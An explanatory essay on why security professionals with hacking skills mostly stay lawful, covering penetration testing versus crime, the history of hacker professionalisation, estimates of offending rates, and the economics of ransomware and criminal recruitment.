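# Why security professionals who could attack systems usually do not

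## What is the difference between attacking a system and testing it?

Computer security is the work of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who would steal the data, damage it or lock its owners out. Hospitals, banks, governments and most sizeable companies employ staff or hire specialist firms to do this work. Some security workers watch networks for intruders, while others design defences, write policy or clean up after break-ins. A smaller number break into their clients' systems, with the clients' permission, to find weak points before criminals do.

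Anyone who can break into a client's system to test it can also break into a stranger's. Security workers who do this have dual-use expertise, meaning skill that serves protection and harm equally well, so the skill alone does not show what its holder intends. Employers assume that these workers will not use it for crime. Whether employers are right, and what keeps the workers honest if they are (good salaries, fear of prison, reputation, professional rules, conscience), are mostly questions about people, but asking them properly requires some technical vocabulary.

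### Flaws, exploits and permission

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. Many are mundane, such as settings left at an insecure default. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts these first in its list of the kinds that testers exploit most often. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. Some public databases carry exploit code for known flaws, so having an exploit proves little about the person who has it.

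A zero-day is a vulnerability, or an exploit for one, that the product's maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to fix. Ordinary criminals seldom need one. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, explains that zero-days are expensive to develop and that many devices remain unpatched against known flaws.

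A penetration test is an attack made on a system to find its weaknesses, with the owner's written permission. This permission is called authorisation, and it comes with a scope, which limits what the testers may touch, how, and when. The NCSC's page on its scheme of approved testing firms, *CHECK penetration testing*, describes the method as "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". *Bridging the Gap* (Modesti, Golightly and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hacking tools, likewise finds that testers and attackers use essentially the same techniques, and that the important difference is the owner's authorisation and the agreed scope.

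Security professionals describe these differences with coloured hats. A white hat works with permission, and a black hat attacks for gain or harm. A grey hat acts without permission but without clear malice, like someone who probes a stranger's website uninvited and then tells the owner about the hole. Usage varies, which can mislead. *A Survey on Ethical Hacking* (Yaacoub, Noura and colleagues, 2021) defines a grey hat as a mercenary who attacks or defends for whoever pays most. On any of these definitions, the colour describes conduct, not competence. The survey adds that some of today's white hats used to be black hats.

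### One hospital website, two visitors

In August and September 2022, hired testers attacked a hospital in the southeastern United States with more than 300 beds. HHS OIG's *A Large Southeastern Hospital Could Improve Certain Security Controls* (2026) describes what they found. HHS OIG is the Office of Inspector General, which audits the US Department of Health and Human Services. One of the hospital's public web applications did not properly check what visitors typed into it, so an intruder might have been able to enter their own commands. Suppose a thief had found the same flaw in the same week.

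Before the testers touched anything, the auditors, the testing firm and the hospital had all signed rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties set for a test. The thief has signed no such agreement, and under the anti-hacking laws of most countries that is enough to make the break-in a crime, whatever the thief does next.

The rules named four web applications, and the testers kept to them. Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to check that every public address on a client's list belongs to the client. They also note that an organisation may ban particular tools, confine the work to certain hours, or have the test stop before a step that would do damage. A thief is not limited to a list of targets, and probably did not set out to attack this hospital. According to the NCSC, most criminals scan the internet for a weak product,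 or buy access from brokers who have already got in somewhere, and only afterwards sort the results for victims likely to pay. If the hospital's website leads to a supplier's network, the thief can go into that network too.

Between those two points the work is nearly identical. Tester and thief both find out which of the hospital's machines face the internet and what software runs on them, then compare that software with lists of known flaws. Both try a flaw to see whether it works, and use whatever they gain to get further in. Scarfone and colleagues expect successful testers to install more tools on the machine they have entered and look for others, just as an intruder would. Modesti and colleagues, drawing on Yaacoub and colleagues, break an attack into reconnaissance, scanning, gaining access, maintaining access and covering tracks. The two clearly differ only at the last stage, when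 the thief wipes the evidence and the tester hands over a written log of everything.

A test can look exactly like an attack to the hospital being tested. In a companion audit, HHS OIG's *A Small Southeastern Hospital Had Effective Cybersecurity Controls*, the smaller hospital's monitoring flagged the auditors' simulated attack as suspicious. That was the correct response, because nothing in the traffic could have shown that the auditors had a signed agreement.

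Testers and criminals differ in what they do with the access they gain. The testers at the large hospital also sent its staff 2,171 fake emails, the last 500 of which the hospital's defences blocked. Of the remaining 1,671, 108 led someone to click the link, and one person typed a username and password into the testers' imitation website. That login let the testers into an application for managing staff accounts, which asked for no second proof of identity. They could see the employee's registered devices and the controls for removing them and switching off the extra login check. They changed nothing, because they had agreed with the hospital not to. According to HHS OIG, a criminal with the same access might have deleted the employee's devices, tricked someone into approving new ones, and moved on to other systems.

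The testers then told the hospital about the website flaw, and the hospital says it repaired the application and put it behind a filter for malicious traffic. It agreed with all four of the auditors' recommendations. The report appeared more than three years after the test and leaves out the hospital's name to avoid making it a target.

After breaking into a system, a criminal may send its owner a ransom note instead of the report a tester would write. Ransomware is malicious software that locks victims out of their own files, usually by encrypting them, so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Many of the people who deploy it did not write it. Ransomware affiliates, for example, rent the software from its operators and attack victims with it in return for a share of the ransom. Other groups steal data without encrypting it and threaten to publish it. The NCSC says criminals favour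 this approach against health services because patient privacy matters so much there. Groups that steal data commonly run "leak sites", where they name the victims who refuse to pay.

An attack can do severe damage even when no ransom note arrives. In *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*, Antoniuk (2026) reported that an attack in November 2026 encrypted the databases of the island's largest hospital. Doctors postponed operations and suspended radiotherapy, and couriers carried paper between departments. Management said it had received no ransom demand. Investigators were examining whether the intruders had entered through an IT supplier, a route that a tester's scope would normally exclude.

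Immediate disruption does not reliably distinguish an attack from a test. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a penetration test can damage systems or make them unusable, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. A clumsy test could force a hospital to cancel an afternoon of appointments, while a thief who copies a file and leaves might disrupt nothing. The tester and the thief differ in whether they have consent and in what they intend to do with the access.

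### Why defenders learn to attack

Security professionals need to learn attack skills, despite the danger, because nobody can judge a defence without trying to break it. Automated scanners can find possible flaws, but they raise many false alarms, and Scarfone and colleagues explain that only exploiting a flaw confirms it. Most penetration tests also look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would.

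The two hospital audits show both the value and the limits of attack testing. At the small hospital, simulated attacks gave positive evidence that the defences worked. The large hospital had already run its own scans and paid outside testers, but it still missed a flaw in its website, which it said a vendor's software update had introduced. An attack test therefore shows only what those testers could do to that system in that month, though a review of policies and settings alone would have provided even less evidence.

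Employers therefore ask explicitly for attack skills. Scarfone and colleagues want penetration testers to know how to evade security detection. UK Government Security's *Penetration testing*, which defines the skill for government staff, includes carrying out exploits where appropriate, as well as setting the scope and reporting findings. Testers' experience also informs design. Turner reports that the NCSC used feedback from penetration testers when it wrote advice on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. That advice gave high priority to secure design, separated networks and good monitoring.

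### How breaking in became a job

People were paid to break into computers before computer security was a profession. In the 1970s the US armed forces and their contractors formed "tiger teams", small groups of specialists who tried to get into military computers before an enemy did. The larger change came in the 1990s, from a hacker underground that the press and the authorities mostly regarded as criminal. *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), a history by Goerzen and Coleman for the research institute Data & Society, traces how members of that underground made themselves employable by companies such as banks.

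In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an open mailing list where anyone could post a vulnerability in full. Until then the main public source had been the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, whose advisories were slow and often vague. The abridged version of Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes people with NASA addresses talking with hackers who wrote from domains like crimelab.com. Supporters of "full disclosure" argued that attackers already knew the methods and administrators needed to know them too. Opponents answered that it armed attackers, and that pressing vendors this way was close to extortion. Both sides had a point, and much of the industry later settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the maker and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed delay. Some makers now pay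 for these reports through bug bounties.

Hackers also improved their image through publicity stunts, work with journalists and the hat labels, which let them announce how willing they were to work inside the law, according to Goerzen and Coleman. The hats therefore began partly as public relations and are weak evidence of how any particular hacker behaves. The campaign worked. Members of the Boston hacker group L0pht testified to the US Congress in 1998, and the security firm @stake acquired the group in 2000, according to IBM, which later employed one of the members. Microsoft dismissed hackers' complaints about its products for much of the 1990s, but by 2002 Bill Gates was calling security the company's highest priority. Microsoft went on to hire some of its critics, a policy one L0pht member summed up for Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them".

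In interviews, many hackers described a sense of responsibility that grew with their knowledge. That may well be true, though some of them had careers that depended on others believing it. There is better historical evidence that a lawful market for attack skills opened and that a good number of people who had learned those skills without permission moved into it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some went to work for the government.

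### Ability, motive and opportunity

Investigators commonly ask whether a suspect had the ability, motive, and opportunity to commit a crime. Most people lack the ability to commit most crimes of intrusion, but penetration testers have it, since their employers hired them for it.

Security professionals differ in their ability to attack systems, however. Someone who writes security policy or watches alerts may not know how to do what the testers did to that hospital. Criminals also need less skill than one might suppose. The NCSC attributes most ransomware incidents to basic failures such as missing updates and weak passwords, and notes that intruders can buy exploits and entry points from one another. A person with a motive but little skill can therefore buy some of the capability a professional already has.

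The job also often gives testers the opportunity to attack. In tests that simulate a malicious employee, the client gives them some access to its internal network and the information an ordinary member of staff would have. By the end, they have a list of the client's weaknesses, some of which nobody has yet repaired. Few outsiders are trusted with as much access or knowledge, and a tester who misused either would be an insider attacker. However, a tester who stole from a client would be an obvious suspect, because the client knows the testers' names, the dates they worked and the addresses they attacked from. Testers would not have this disadvantage if they stole from strangers, many of whom have unrepaired systems on the internet.

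The remaining factor is motive. Modesti and colleagues list economic gain, competitive advantage, revenge and politics among the reasons for attacks, and there is no sign that security workers are immune to any of them. If professionals with the ability and the opportunity rarely attack, something else must restrain them. Several possible restraints usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A well-paid tester who fears prison, values a good name and thinks theft is wrong will behave the same way as one who has only the salary to lose. The informative cases are those where some restraints are missing, such as a skilled person who has no decent job on offer, or one living in a country whose authorities tolerate attacks on foreigners.

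## How many security professionals commit computer crimes?

Nobody knows exactly how many security professionals commit computer crimes, because offenders hide what they do and the profession has no single licence or register to check against a list of convicts. The belief that security professionals usually stay within the law therefore depends on indirect evidence, much of it about similar groups such as IT workers and students. That evidence is good enough to support "usually", but not to show whether the exceptions are one in twenty or one in several thousand.

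### What colleagues suspect

The closest to a direct estimate is Osterman Research's *White Hat, Black Hat and the Emergence of the Gray Hat* (2018), a survey paid for by the security software company Malwarebytes. In May and June 2018, Osterman surveyed 900 people who managed or did security work at organisations with 200 to 10,000 employees. Two hundred were in the United States, and 175 each were in the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and Singapore. On average, they believed that 4.6% of their security colleagues were "gray hats", a term Osterman used in yet another sense, to mean people who keep a security job and commit computer crimes on the side.

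British respondents gave the highest figure, 7.9%. BetaNews' *Lure of cybercrime leads security professionals to become 'gray hats'* attributes this figure to the United States, and its other "US" percentages also match the British column of Osterman's results.

Both numbers are based on respondents' guesses about other people, so neither is a rate of offending. One respondent may have worked with someone who later went to prison, while another may only distrust a colleague. Several people can count the same offender, which raises the numbers, and a careful offender may escape everyone's notice, which lowers them. Nobody can tell which error is larger. Osterman also says the question was about colleagues' willingness to become gray hats, but presents the answers as the share who already are.

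The survey's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Suppose 4.6% of security workers were criminals, and each respondent knew 50 colleagues well enough to know whether they were. About nine in ten respondents would then know an offender. Only 41.4% said they knew, or had known, someone who had taken part in black hat activity, and that person need not have worked in security. The two answers agree only if each respondent knew about eleven colleagues that well. If most offenders keep their secret, it is hard to see how the respondents arrived at 4.6%.

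Respondents' answers about themselves are more useful. Of those surveyed, 12.2% had considered black hat activity, and 21.7% said someone had approached them about it. Considering a crime may mean only an idle thought, and some people will have denied having considered one. Osterman did not ask whether respondents had committed such crimes. American respondents were the most likely to know an offender (50.5%) and the least likely to have considered offending (8.0%), so knowing an offender is a poor guide to a respondent's own inclinations.

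Malwarebytes sells protection against computer crime, so it had an interest in an alarming result. This may explain why a guess about colleagues appears in the summary as "a serious threat", though it does not make the answers false.

### Suspects in the Dutch police files

Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course*, linked Dutch police files to population records for 2000 to 2012, excluding 2010, to study every adult resident whom the police had suspected of a crime in that time. The police had suspected 870 of them of cybercrime and 1,144,740 of traditional crime, including 470 suspected of both. The study defined cybercrime as offences that cannot exist without computers, such as hacking, spreading malicious software or flooding a website with traffic until it fails. It counted online fraud as traditional crime.

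The researchers compared each person with themselves in different years. Comparing people with jobs to people without would have been misleading, since the two groups also differ in upbringing, temperament and much else. If someone became a suspect more often in the years when they lived alone, their upbringing cannot be the reason, because it was the same in every year. The researchers also adjusted for age and for changes over time, including the police getting better at finding hackers.

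The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A ratio of 0.69 means the odds of becoming a suspect were 31% lower in one situation than in the other, and a ratio above 1 means they were higher.

| Situation | Compared with | Cybercrime | Traditional crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with a partner | Living alone | 0.69 | 0.79 |
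| Living with a partner and child | Living alone | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Living with a child but no partner | Living alone | 1.81 | 1.07 |
| Job outside IT | No job | 0.90 (not significant) | 0.93 |
| Job in IT | No job | 1.14 (not significant) | 0.89 |
| Studying a subject other than IT | Not studying | 1.10 (not significant) | 0.92 |
| Studying IT | Not studying | 1.06 (not significant) | 0.88 |

Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues had expected a partner to make no difference to cybercrime, since someone in the same room may not know what is happening on the screen. But living with a partner and child was associated with a 46% fall in the odds of cybercrime, compared with 19% for traditional crime, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the fear of damaging a relationship restrains people even when nobody is watching them, and that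 family life may leave less time alone at a computer. Some people may also lose interest in crime at about the time they settle down. Comparing the same people over time cannot rule that out, because the two changes happen together. Lone parents had higher odds than people living alone, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

The results on work matter more for security professionals, but they are much weaker. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues had predicted that a job in IT would raise the odds of cybercrime, because it brings knowledge, access and sometimes an approach from criminals looking for technical help. The ratio of 1.14 is consistent with that prediction, but with so few suspects the uncertainty runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.8, so an IT job might cut the odds by almost a third or nearly double them. The researchers argue that statistical significance matters less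 than usual because they had the whole population of suspects and not a sample. That seems too generous, because chance plays a large part in which hackers the police identify, and with different luck the 870 suspects would have been partly different people.

The study also cannot show what share of security professionals commit computer crimes. Everyone in it was a suspect at least once, so it can show in which years known suspects offended but not what proportion of IT workers ever do. The police files count both a sophisticated intrusion and guessing someone's password as cybercrime, without separating them. An IT job might also be selling software or running a help desk, with no security work.

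The police files also leave out offenders whom the police never found. In a Dutch victim survey for 2016 alone, 4.9% of the population reported malicious hacking of a computer, email account, website or online profile, while the police files yielded 870 suspects over the whole study. Many of the attackers were probably abroad, and Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues note an argument that the most skilled ones are. If security workers who offend are better than average at hiding, they are more likely than other offenders to be missing from the files.

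### A price for a medical record

In *Economic Incentives and Perceptions as Critical Factors for Understanding Insider Hacking Behavior* (2024), Amo, Sanders and colleagues at the University at Buffalo avoided the problem of detection by asking undergraduates in information systems and data analytics classes what they would do in an imaginary case. Each student was to imagine working in computer support at a hospital, with a large student loan, a rent increase and credit cards at their limit. A friend at a media company wants information about a very famous patient, and handing it over would break HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records. The researchers randomly assigned each student an imaginary salary of $30,000, $55,000 or $100,000 and asked how much money it would take for them to hand over the information.

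Of the 523 students whose answers the researchers kept, 306 (58%) named a price and 41% refused any sum. Seventy of those who named a price thought the chance of being caught was 93%. Students with higher imaginary salaries tended to name higher prices, though the effect was small.

The 58% is less alarming because 107 students wanted more than a million dollars, which few gossip columnists or people with a grudge could pay. About 10% of students would have done it for less than $10,000, and another 8% for between $10,000 and $100,000, so fewer than one in five named a sum that someone might plausibly offer.

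In an earlier abstract of the same paper, which is still in the conference's online repository, Amo and colleagues reported that 222 students, or 42%, named a price. Every other detail in the two abstracts is the same, including the 523 participants, so a second experiment cannot explain the difference. Most likely, someone reported the wrong group. If 306 students named a price, 217 (41%) did not, which is close to 222. This remains a guess, because the match is not exact and the researchers give no explanation. The 58% figure has better support. It agrees with the breakdown in the full paper, and the university repeated it when it announced a forthcoming journal version, as Manne (2026) reported in *Study finds many industry insiders would illegally sell personal health data*.

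That headline is also wrong because the "industry insiders" were undergraduates. Amo and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that students will soon enter the workforce and have less reason than employees to give respectable answers. *Good News and Bad News About Incentives* (Gaia, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows how much the choice matters. It also had a final sample of 523 students and gave them five cases. When the students imagined being a nurse's aide on $30,000 a year, 46% named a price, compared with 35% when they imagined being a doctor on $200,000. When the money would pay for treatment to save the student's mother, 78% accepted it.

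Gaia and colleagues first tested their questions on 96 medical residents and business executives studying for a degree. Only six named a price for breaking the law. The researchers suspect that people with high status conceal their willingness to break the law, so they left this group out of the main study. But people with good careers also have more to lose, and some may have answered truthfully. Security professionals are probably more like the residents than the students in this respect, since many already have a salary and a reputation to protect.

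In the 2024 paper, students who were more attracted to lawful hacking also showed more interest in criminal hacking, and asked for less money to leak the record. The link between the two interests was strong, with a coefficient of 0.63, where 0 means no link. Amo and colleagues warn that this does not necessarily make white hats more likely to "go bad". For the questions about lawful hacking, students were told to assume that they worked for a government agency and would not face prosecution, then asked whether they would like to crack passwords or sneak into buildings. For the questions about criminal hacking, they were told to assume that they would not get caught. Both sets of questions therefore measured interest in hacking without the risk of punishment, among people who may never have hacked anything.

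### A rough range

It is still possible to put loose limits on the rate. Court cases are the natural starting point for the lower limit. According to the United States Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024), federal courts sentenced 525 people in fiscal years 2014 to 2021, between 55 and 81 a year, for offences in which they used hacking, a term that here includes phishing. NIST's *Cybersecurity Workforce Demand* (2025) puts the American security workforce at 1,251,007. If all 525 had been security professionals, about 0.04% of the workforce, or one in 2,400, would have received a federal sentence over those eight years.

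The 525 were certainly not all security professionals, and most probably had other jobs or none. The Commission does not give their occupations, but it reports that 22% of everyone who used hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web in a federal crime had a college degree. Among American security workers the share is more than two-thirds, according to the *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) from NCSES, the US government's centre for science and engineering statistics. Some security professionals do have convictions, so the true lower limit is above zero but below 0.04%.

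NCSES found that the security workforce could be anywhere from 164,000 to 3,492,000 people, depending on which occupations count as security work, so 525 offenders would be between 0.015% and 0.3% of it.

The only available upper limit is Osterman's 4.6%, which is about a hundred times higher. At that rate, about 57,500 people in the American security workforce would be committing computer crimes. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* reports a 2024 estimate of 5.5 million security workers worldwide, of whom about 250,000 would be committing computer crimes at the same rate. The 4.6% is not a true maximum, because colleagues cannot suspect crimes that nobody has noticed. The students' 58% would be a worse upper limit, because it measures how people without security jobs say they would respond to a hypothetical offer.

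Undetected crime could account for the entire gap between the two limits. Even detected hacking offences rarely reach court. In 2019, fewer than 1% of some 17,600 British cases led to a prosecution, according to ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019*. Between April 2020 and March 2025, 992 offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's anti-hacking law, reached a first hearing, or about 200 a year, according to prosecutors' figures on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business.

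However, the share of cases that reach court is a poor guide to the share of offenders who do, because one person can attack thousands of victims and many attackers live abroad. Gaia and colleagues cite a security expert's estimate that 10,000 people go free for each one caught. If that ratio held for the 525 Americans, there would be about 5.25 million offenders, more than four times the security workforce. Either the estimate is far too high or nearly all of the offenders work outside security.

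The table shows how the American figure of 0.04% changes under some milder assumptions. No evidence supports these assumptions, which are included only to show how sensitive the figure is to them.

| Share of the 525 who worked in security | Courts sentenced every offender | Courts sentenced one in ten | Courts sentenced one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| One in ten | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
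| One in a hundred | 0.0004% | 0.004% | 0.04% |

The table's highest estimate, 4.2%, assumes that courts miss 99 of every 100 offenders and that every offender is a security professional. That figure is close to what Osterman's respondents guessed. The middle estimate, one professional in 2,400, is no better supported, but its assumptions are less extreme.

Even if 4.6% of security professionals commit computer crimes, more than 95% do not. For most of them to be offenders, hidden crime would have to be many times more common than colleagues suspect, yet only 12% admit to having even considered it. It is harder to tell whether security professionals offend less than other people with the same skills, because nobody has a figure for those people either.

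## Does crime pay a skilled attacker better than a security job?

A few criminals earn far more than any salaried security tester, but for most skilled people in rich countries, crime probably pays less than the job they already have, even before they count the risk of prison. The comparison is very different in countries where legal technical work pays a tenth as much.

The standard way of making this comparison comes from a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker. The essay, reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. For a security professional, the largest cost is often the opportunity cost, which is the lawful income and standing lost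 by turning to crime.

### Becker's model

A person offends when

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y) > U(W)

- p is the chance of conviction.
- Y is the income from the offence. Becker includes "psychic" income, such as excitement.
- f is the punishment, converted into money.
- W is what the person could earn lawfully with the same time. Becker describes this in words and gives it no symbol.
- U is utility, or how much a given sum is worth to that person.

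The left side averages two outcomes, conviction and escape, weighted by their probabilities. If every dollar is worth the same to the person, the condition simplifies to Y − pf > W, meaning that the criminal income, minus the punishment times its probability, must exceed the lawful income.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester earns $100,000 a year and could make $300,000 a year from crime. A conviction would cost five years' salary plus another $500,000 for fines, lawyers and the misery of prison, or $1 million in total. If the chance of conviction is 10% a year, the expected punishment is $100,000 a year. That leaves $200,000 a year from crime, twice the salary. The table shows how much better or worse off the tester would be each year as a criminal at different salaries and chances of conviction.

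| Lawful salary | Cost of a conviction | 1% chance | 10% chance | 20% chance | Chance at which crime stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $600,000 | +$274,000 | +$220,000 | +$160,000 | 47% |
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | +$190,000 | +$100,000 | $0 | 20% |
| $200,000 | $1,500,000 | +$85,000 | −$50,000 | −$200,000 | 7% |

Doubling the chance of conviction from 10% to 20% wipes out the $100,000 advantage of crime. Doubling the salary does more, turning the advantage into a loss of $50,000, because the tester then gives up more by turning to crime and would also lose more in prison. Becker notes that a given sentence generally costs more to people who could earn more outside. When conviction is very unlikely, salary matters even more relative to the chance of conviction. Doubling that chance from 1% to 2% costs a tester earning $100,000 only $10,000 a year.

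All this assumes that the tester resigns. Someone who attacks strangers in the evenings keeps the salary unless caught. FindLaw's version of the model fits that person better because it compares the present income with a gamble between that income plus a gain and that income minus a punishment. If the same tester could make $50,000 a year on the side, the crime would pay as long as the chance of conviction stayed below about 5%. The limit would be about 8% on a salary of $20,000 and about 3% on $200,000. A good salary therefore restrains a part-time criminal much less than someone choosing between two careers.

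The answer also depends on attitudes to risk. Most people would not swap a safe $100,000 for a gamble worth $100,000 on average, so a cautious tester would stay honest in some cases where the table favours crime. Becker argued from American data on felonies such as burglary that offenders on the whole prefer risk, and that at the margin they earn less from crime than they could from safer lawful work. Those data are from the 1960s, and hackers may be different.

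### Salaries and ransoms

The example's result depends mostly on the invented criminal income of $300,000, so it matters whether attackers really earn that much. Lawful pay is easy to find in official figures. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*, the median analyst earned $129,180 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for the median American worker. The lowest-paid tenth of analysts earned less than $75,090 and the best-paid tenth more than $199,850. Analysts could also leave security to write software, where the median was $134,040.

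Ransom payments are the best-documented criminal income. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found $892 million in payments for 2024 and about $820 million for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The company expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. Attackers claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, but only 28% of victims paid, the lowest share on record.

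The ransoms Chainalysis traced worldwide are a small sum to divide among skilled people. The Bureau counts 192,900 information security analysts in the United States, a narrower group than the 1.25 million people in NIST's count of the security workforce. At the median salary, employers pay those analysts about $25 billion a year, roughly thirty times the traced ransoms. If a tenth of the analysts took up ransomware, replaced every existing gang and collected the same total, each would receive about $42,500. Ransoms are only one kind of criminal income and some payments escape tracing, but the total would have to be several times larger for each share to match the median salary.

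The attackers best placed to earn more than the average are ransomware affiliates, who keep most of each ransom. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) traced payments to the Conti gang and found 17 ransom addresses where the money was immediately split between the gang and an affiliate. The gang most often kept 20%.

Estimates of what an affiliate earns on those terms depend on which ransoms are counted. In cases handled in the third quarter of 2026 by Coveware, a firm that helps victims of extortion, the median payment was $400,000 and the average just over $1 million, according to the firm's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). An affiliate who kept 80% of one median payment would have $320,000, about two and a half years' pay for the median American analyst. But Chainalysis put the median payment for 2025 at $59,565, probably because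 it also sees small victims who never hire a firm like Coveware. The affiliate's share of that would be about $47,700, so matching the analyst's pay would take nearly three payments a year. With 28% of victims paying, that means about ten successful attacks. Affiliates also often share the work and the money with others.

Competition has grown too. The security company Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed ransomware attacks in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). In Coveware's cases from the same quarter, nearly 80% of victims paid nothing.

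### Inside a gang's payroll

Conti also paid people salaries, and its records are unusually good because a Ukrainian security researcher leaked its internal chats in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Gray and colleagues analysed more than 168,000 messages and the Bitcoin addresses in them. In one message, a manager called "mango" gave the monthly budget for a team of 81 as $146,294. That is about $1,800 each, or roughly $21,700 a year, a sixth of the American median. Krebs on Security (2022), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reported that most employees earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a month, though mango wrote that some programmers made $5,000 to $10,000. When the gang advertised jobs at $2,000 a month, people on criminal forums commented that it was recruiting "galley slaves".

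Conti's money went mostly to the people at the top. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in income to the gang, more than double the $31.2 million in expenses they found. Their income figure is certainly too low, since Chainalysis attributes $180 million to Conti for 2021 alone. The researchers also totaled the payments to addresses that individual members claimed as their own. Over about twenty months, the highest earner, "tramp", received $1.2 million and "mango" received $470,000. The fifth-highest, "andy", received $98,000, less than the median American analyst earns in one year. These sums are minimums, since some members probably had other addresses that nobody mentioned in the chats. Even so, Conti looks like a business with rich owners and ordinary staff, and a newcomer would be more likely to join the staff.

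The work was dull as well. One Conti employee told a new colleague that Microsoft updated its antivirus software about every four hours, so the staff had to keep testing whether it could detect the gang's malware. He called the job "not difficult, but monotonous". Krebs found high turnover, and people complaining of days without sleep and managers who ignored requests for time off. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) had already described how keeping criminal services running takes a lot of tedious maintenance and customer support, with little of the excitement that draws people to hacking. In Becker's terms, the psychic part of Y can be negative.

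### Testers who thought the work was lawful

A gang can cut its wage bill by hiring people who do not know they are working for criminals. FIN7, which stole more than 20 million payment card records from American businesses, did this at least twice by setting up a fake security company.

The later of the two, Bastion Secure, advertised for programmers and system administrators on ordinary Russian and Ukrainian job sites at $800 to $1,200 a month. Recorded Future's *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware* describes the hiring process through a source for Gemini Advisory, a fraud research firm, who went through it. The company's website was largely copied from a real security firm's. An "HR representative" interviewed the source over the messaging app Telegram, and the company then asked for a signed contract and a non-disclosure agreement. It went on to give the source practice assignments,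 an offer of training, and files that a penetration tester might use. Gemini's analysts later identified the files as disguised versions of FIN7's attack tools.

The first real assignment from Bastion Secure, FIN7's imitation of a security firm, showed that the work was criminal. The company provided access to a "client" network and asked for information about its administrators, shared files and backups, which a ransomware gang needs before it locks the network. It supplied no legal documents to show that the client had given permission. It also insisted on tools that avoided detection and threatened a heavy fine for installing antivirus software.

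Recorded Future attributes the scheme to greed. Willing accomplices would expect a share of ransoms worth millions, while unwitting employees would accept a normal local salary. This fits Becker's model, since people who know about a risk want payment for taking it. Andrii Kolpakov, a Ukrainian who managed other hackers for FIN7 and whom the group called a "pen tester", knew the risk. According to the US Department of Justice's *High-Level Member of Hacking Group Sentenced to Prison*, his pay "far exceeded comparable legitimate employment in Ukraine". He carried on even though he knew that police had arrested other members. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison and ordered him to pay $2.5 million.

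Fedir Hladyr's case lies between the two. He joined FIN7 through its earlier fake firm, Combi Security, which had a website and no real customers. According to the Department of Justice's *High-level organizer of notorious hacking group FIN7 sentenced to ten years*, he admitted that he quickly realised the company was part of a criminal enterprise. He stayed, and came to supervise hackers and run the servers. He already had the job when he realised it was criminal, so he could carry on without ever deciding to leave a lawful career for crime.

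It is harder to say how many recruits never realized they were working for criminals. The security company Bitdefender says it is unclear whether all of Combi's hackers knew. Conti's recruiters were evasive, and told one developer that they did penetration testing for big clients. Staff did not know their employer's name and wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency. Some may have preferred not to find out. Even so, a count of people who work for gangs would include some who never chose crime, and good intentions are not enough to keep a skilled professional's work lawful.

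### Why a break-in is not yet income

Penetration testers know how to break into systems, but access alone sells for little. Darkweb IQ, a firm that monitors criminal markets, found that the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, The Record reports. The median American security analyst earns $439 in about seven hours. Much of this access comes from stolen passwords and takes little skill to get, so an expert might charge more. But the brokers who sell access received about $14 million in traceable payments in 2025, less than 2% of what victims paid in ransoms.

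Most of the money comes after the break-in, from persuading a victim to pay, and an excellent hacker may be bad at that. The returns can also change. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the gang CL0P buys a zero-day in widely used file-transfer software, steals data from as many organisations as possible before anyone notices, and then extorts each one. The first zero-day reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. In that first campaign, in 2021, CL0P hit more than 100 organisations. Coveware estimates that close to a quarter paid and that the gang probably earned tens of millions of dollars. Victims have since learned that nobody can verify that a thief has deleted stolen data. Payment rates for this kind of extortion were still near their historic low in late 2026.

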